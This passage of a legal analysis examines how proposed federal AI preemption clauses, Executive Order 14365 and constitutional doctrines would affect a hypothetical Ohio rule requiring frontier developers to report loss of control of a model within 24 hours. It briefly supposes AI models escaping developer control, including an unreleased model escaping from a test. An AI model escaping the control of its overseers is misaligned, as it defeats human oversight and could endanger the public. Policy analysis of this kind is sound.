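Suppose Ohio requires large frontier developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 24 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The table shows how each federal clause would affect this rule.

| Federal clause | What it would block | Does Ohio's rule survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version (2025) | State laws that regulate AI models and systems | No |
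| Ten-year moratorium, Senate version (2025) | The same laws, in states that accepted new federal broadband money | Yes, if Ohio refused the money |
| Great American AI Act draft, Section 121 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Probably not before a model's release; yes afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) (July text) | "New substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Almost certainly not |
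| Trahan's November revision | State laws less protective than the federal one | Yes, if the federal deadline is longer and covers no more incidents |

**The moratorium** was the broadest proposal. Bullock notes that it would have removed all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". General laws, such as those against fraud, would have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.

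**The Great American AI Act draft** would override only state laws on AI development. Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Ohio could therefore still require a report within 24 hours if a released model escaped control, but probably not if an unreleased model escaped from a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

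Ohio would have one good argument that a model counts as deployed when a company uses it internally. Section 121 defines deployment as making a model "available for use" and does not specify by whom, so making it available to employees may be enough. But the draft's general definition of deployment requires a third party. A court could decide either way, and Congress should settle the point.

Section 121 may also reach further than its sponsors intended. Bullock writes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look at a state law's effects rather than its stated subject. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in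 effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, Section 121 might displace a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

Trahan's office listed far fewer affected laws. It named California's training-data law (AB 2013) and part of the state's law on labeling AI content, and wrote that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. But Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

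The draft's timing is another weakness. Section 121 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the new CAISI and another three months to appoint its director. States could lose their laws five months before the federal program had a director. The draft's audit requirement and the freeze would both expire after three years. Fiefia objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

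In return, the draft would let states help enforce its audit rules. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports and sue developers for violating the rules, which Trahan's office says would prevent the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general also sued over the same violations, a court would have to suspend the state's case on them. A weak federal settlement could then leave the state with no claims to pursue.

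The July FRONTIER Act's preemption clause names incident reporting, so it would almost certainly preempt Ohio's rule. Ohio might argue that a shorter deadline is not a new "substantive" obligation, but a duty to report within a day changes what a developer must do. The word "new" makes it less clear whether the clause covers existing laws. Illinois could argue that its audit requirement is not new because it predates the bill. However, the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If Congress wants to displace those laws, it could avoid the dispute by replacing "new" with "additional".

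Section 9 leaves states free to set rules for their own purchases of AI, so Ohio could refuse to buy from any developer that did not promise to report within 24 hours. This might work well, because a company that already reports to one customer within a day has little reason to make others wait.

Rep. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours and Ohio's is shorter. Ohio's stricter rule would survive. But if it covered only incidents that injured someone, it would also be narrower than the federal rule. The July bill text on Trahan's website counts a loss of control even without an injury. A court might uphold Ohio's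 deadline, or find that the rule as a whole is less protective.

Congress could tell courts to compare each duty separately and let developers send one report to every government that requires it. It could also keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. The July bill would give developers a year after enactment to publish their first safety frameworks, and Trahan's summary does not mention any delay in preemption after enactment.

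Even a federal floor would not preserve every stricter state rule. If federal officials ordered a developer to keep an intrusion secret while they traced a foreign attacker, the developer could not obey both that order and Ohio's rule requiring a report to the state within 24 hours. The federal order would override Ohio's rule in that case. Butler told the December panel that ordinary conflict preemption could resolve direct conflicts of this kind.

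### Preemption without a statute

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

An executive order can tell federal lawyers what to do, but it cannot repeal a state law. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, not just that the president dislikes it. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers.

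**The funding condition** is also open to challenge. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear and related to the program's purpose. The president generally cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorized. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to extend internet access, and the statute doesn't mention AI laws. The administration could reply that the condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which do not pay for building networks, and that officials have discretion over how states use them.

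States have kept legislating despite the threat. Since the order, New York has amended its act, Illinois has enacted its own, and Connecticut's governor has signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws. The proposed statement treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. Any state law is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation, but that rule doesn't show that a conflict exists. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right about a policy statement, which does not bind anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency can displace state law only when it acts within the power Congress has given it. In *Wyeth v.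 Levine* (2009), the Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that its rules displaced certain injury suits.

The FTC's theory also fits frontier laws poorly. Trump's order asked the agency to consider state laws that require developers to alter truthful outputs, on the theory that altering them would deceive customers. A duty to report an escaped agent does not change the outputs customers receive.

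xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI act in suits that could have produced a useful ruling, but Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had decided them. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have encouraged the change, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already delayed it once.

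The White House letter to Utah had no legal force, yet it may have achieved the most. On 12 February 2026, the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Utah's Republican legislators had political reasons to listen that a Democratic legislature would not have. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

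### What states may do while Congress is silent

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states may not interfere with that commerce too much even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. The executive order told the task force to consider it as a ground for lawsuits.

States almost always lose in court when their laws favor local businesses over outsiders. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because they treat developers alike wherever they are based. The exception is New York's law, which exempts academic research only at colleges in the state. A Massachusetts university whose model reached New Yorkers could complain that it faced duties that a New York university did not. The legislature could fix this by extending the exemption to accredited colleges everywhere.

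*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) is the most important recent case. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. Producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because many ordinary state laws affect what people do in other states. A developer therefore can't defeat the Illinois law just by showing that the law made it change its safety program in San Francisco.

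A developer could still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The grower would have needed a $200,000 packing plant, and the Court found that the state's interest did not justify that cost.

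The justices in *Ross* disagreed about *Pike*. Some thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. But six justices supported keeping some form of the test, so a state should be ready to meet it. Ohio's 24-hour rule would probably pass easily, because filing a short report is a small burden and an early warning could save lives. The task force could argue that the benefit is speculative, since no AI catastrophe has happened. But judges applying this test have usually been reluctant to second-guess a state's safety judgments, so the lack of past disasters would hurt Ohio's case less here than under strict First Amendment scrutiny.

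Conflicting state laws are a greater risk. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing equipment. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. Frontier AI developers would face a similar conflict if one state required them to publish a biological test and another forbade it, but not if the states only set different deadlines.

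A state power to halt models would be much harder to defend than a reporting rule. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a takeover offer to shareholders nationwide. If Ohio could order a developer to withdraw a model everywhere, it would similarly be deciding for the other 49 states. A drafter could limit the order to offering or using the model in Ohio. But a developer that couldn't reliably block Ohio users might still have to withdraw the model nationwide, so the state should also allow partial restrictions.

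The federal government's power over foreign affairs also limits state laws. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Court held that the law interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries to settle Holocaust-era insurance claims through negotiation. A state rule requiring disclosure of AI incidents could face the same challenge if the president made an agreement with another country to keep such incidents confidential.

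A general claim that AI matters to foreign policy is not enough to override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that the president could not make Texas follow an international court's judgment without authority from Congress. The March framework's reference to foreign policy is only a recommendation to Congress, so it gives the president even less power over state law. A state would take a larger legal risk if it singled out Chinese developers than if it applied one safety rule to every company.

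### What Congress may not order states to do

Congress can override state laws, but it cannot command state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), New Jersey wanted to legalize sports betting, but a federal law barred states from authorizing it. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law because Congress was dictating what state legislators could not enact. To preempt state law, Congress must use one of its constitutional powers to regulate private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to act free of state rules.

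A court would probably read Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft as giving developers a right to build models free of state rules on development. The section looks vulnerable because it is written as an order that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" certain laws. But in *Murphy* the Court approved a similarly worded statute on airline prices because its effect was to give airlines a right to set their own. The ten-year moratorium would have been a closer case because it came with no federal safety rules, though airline deregulation also left prices mostly to the market. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the clause to say that developers need not comply with the listed kinds of state law.

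Congress also cannot make state officials run a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a federal requirement that local police check gun buyers' backgrounds. The draft and the July FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by letting state attorneys general choose whether to take part. If many declined, Congress would have to give the Justice Department enough staff to enforce the law without them.
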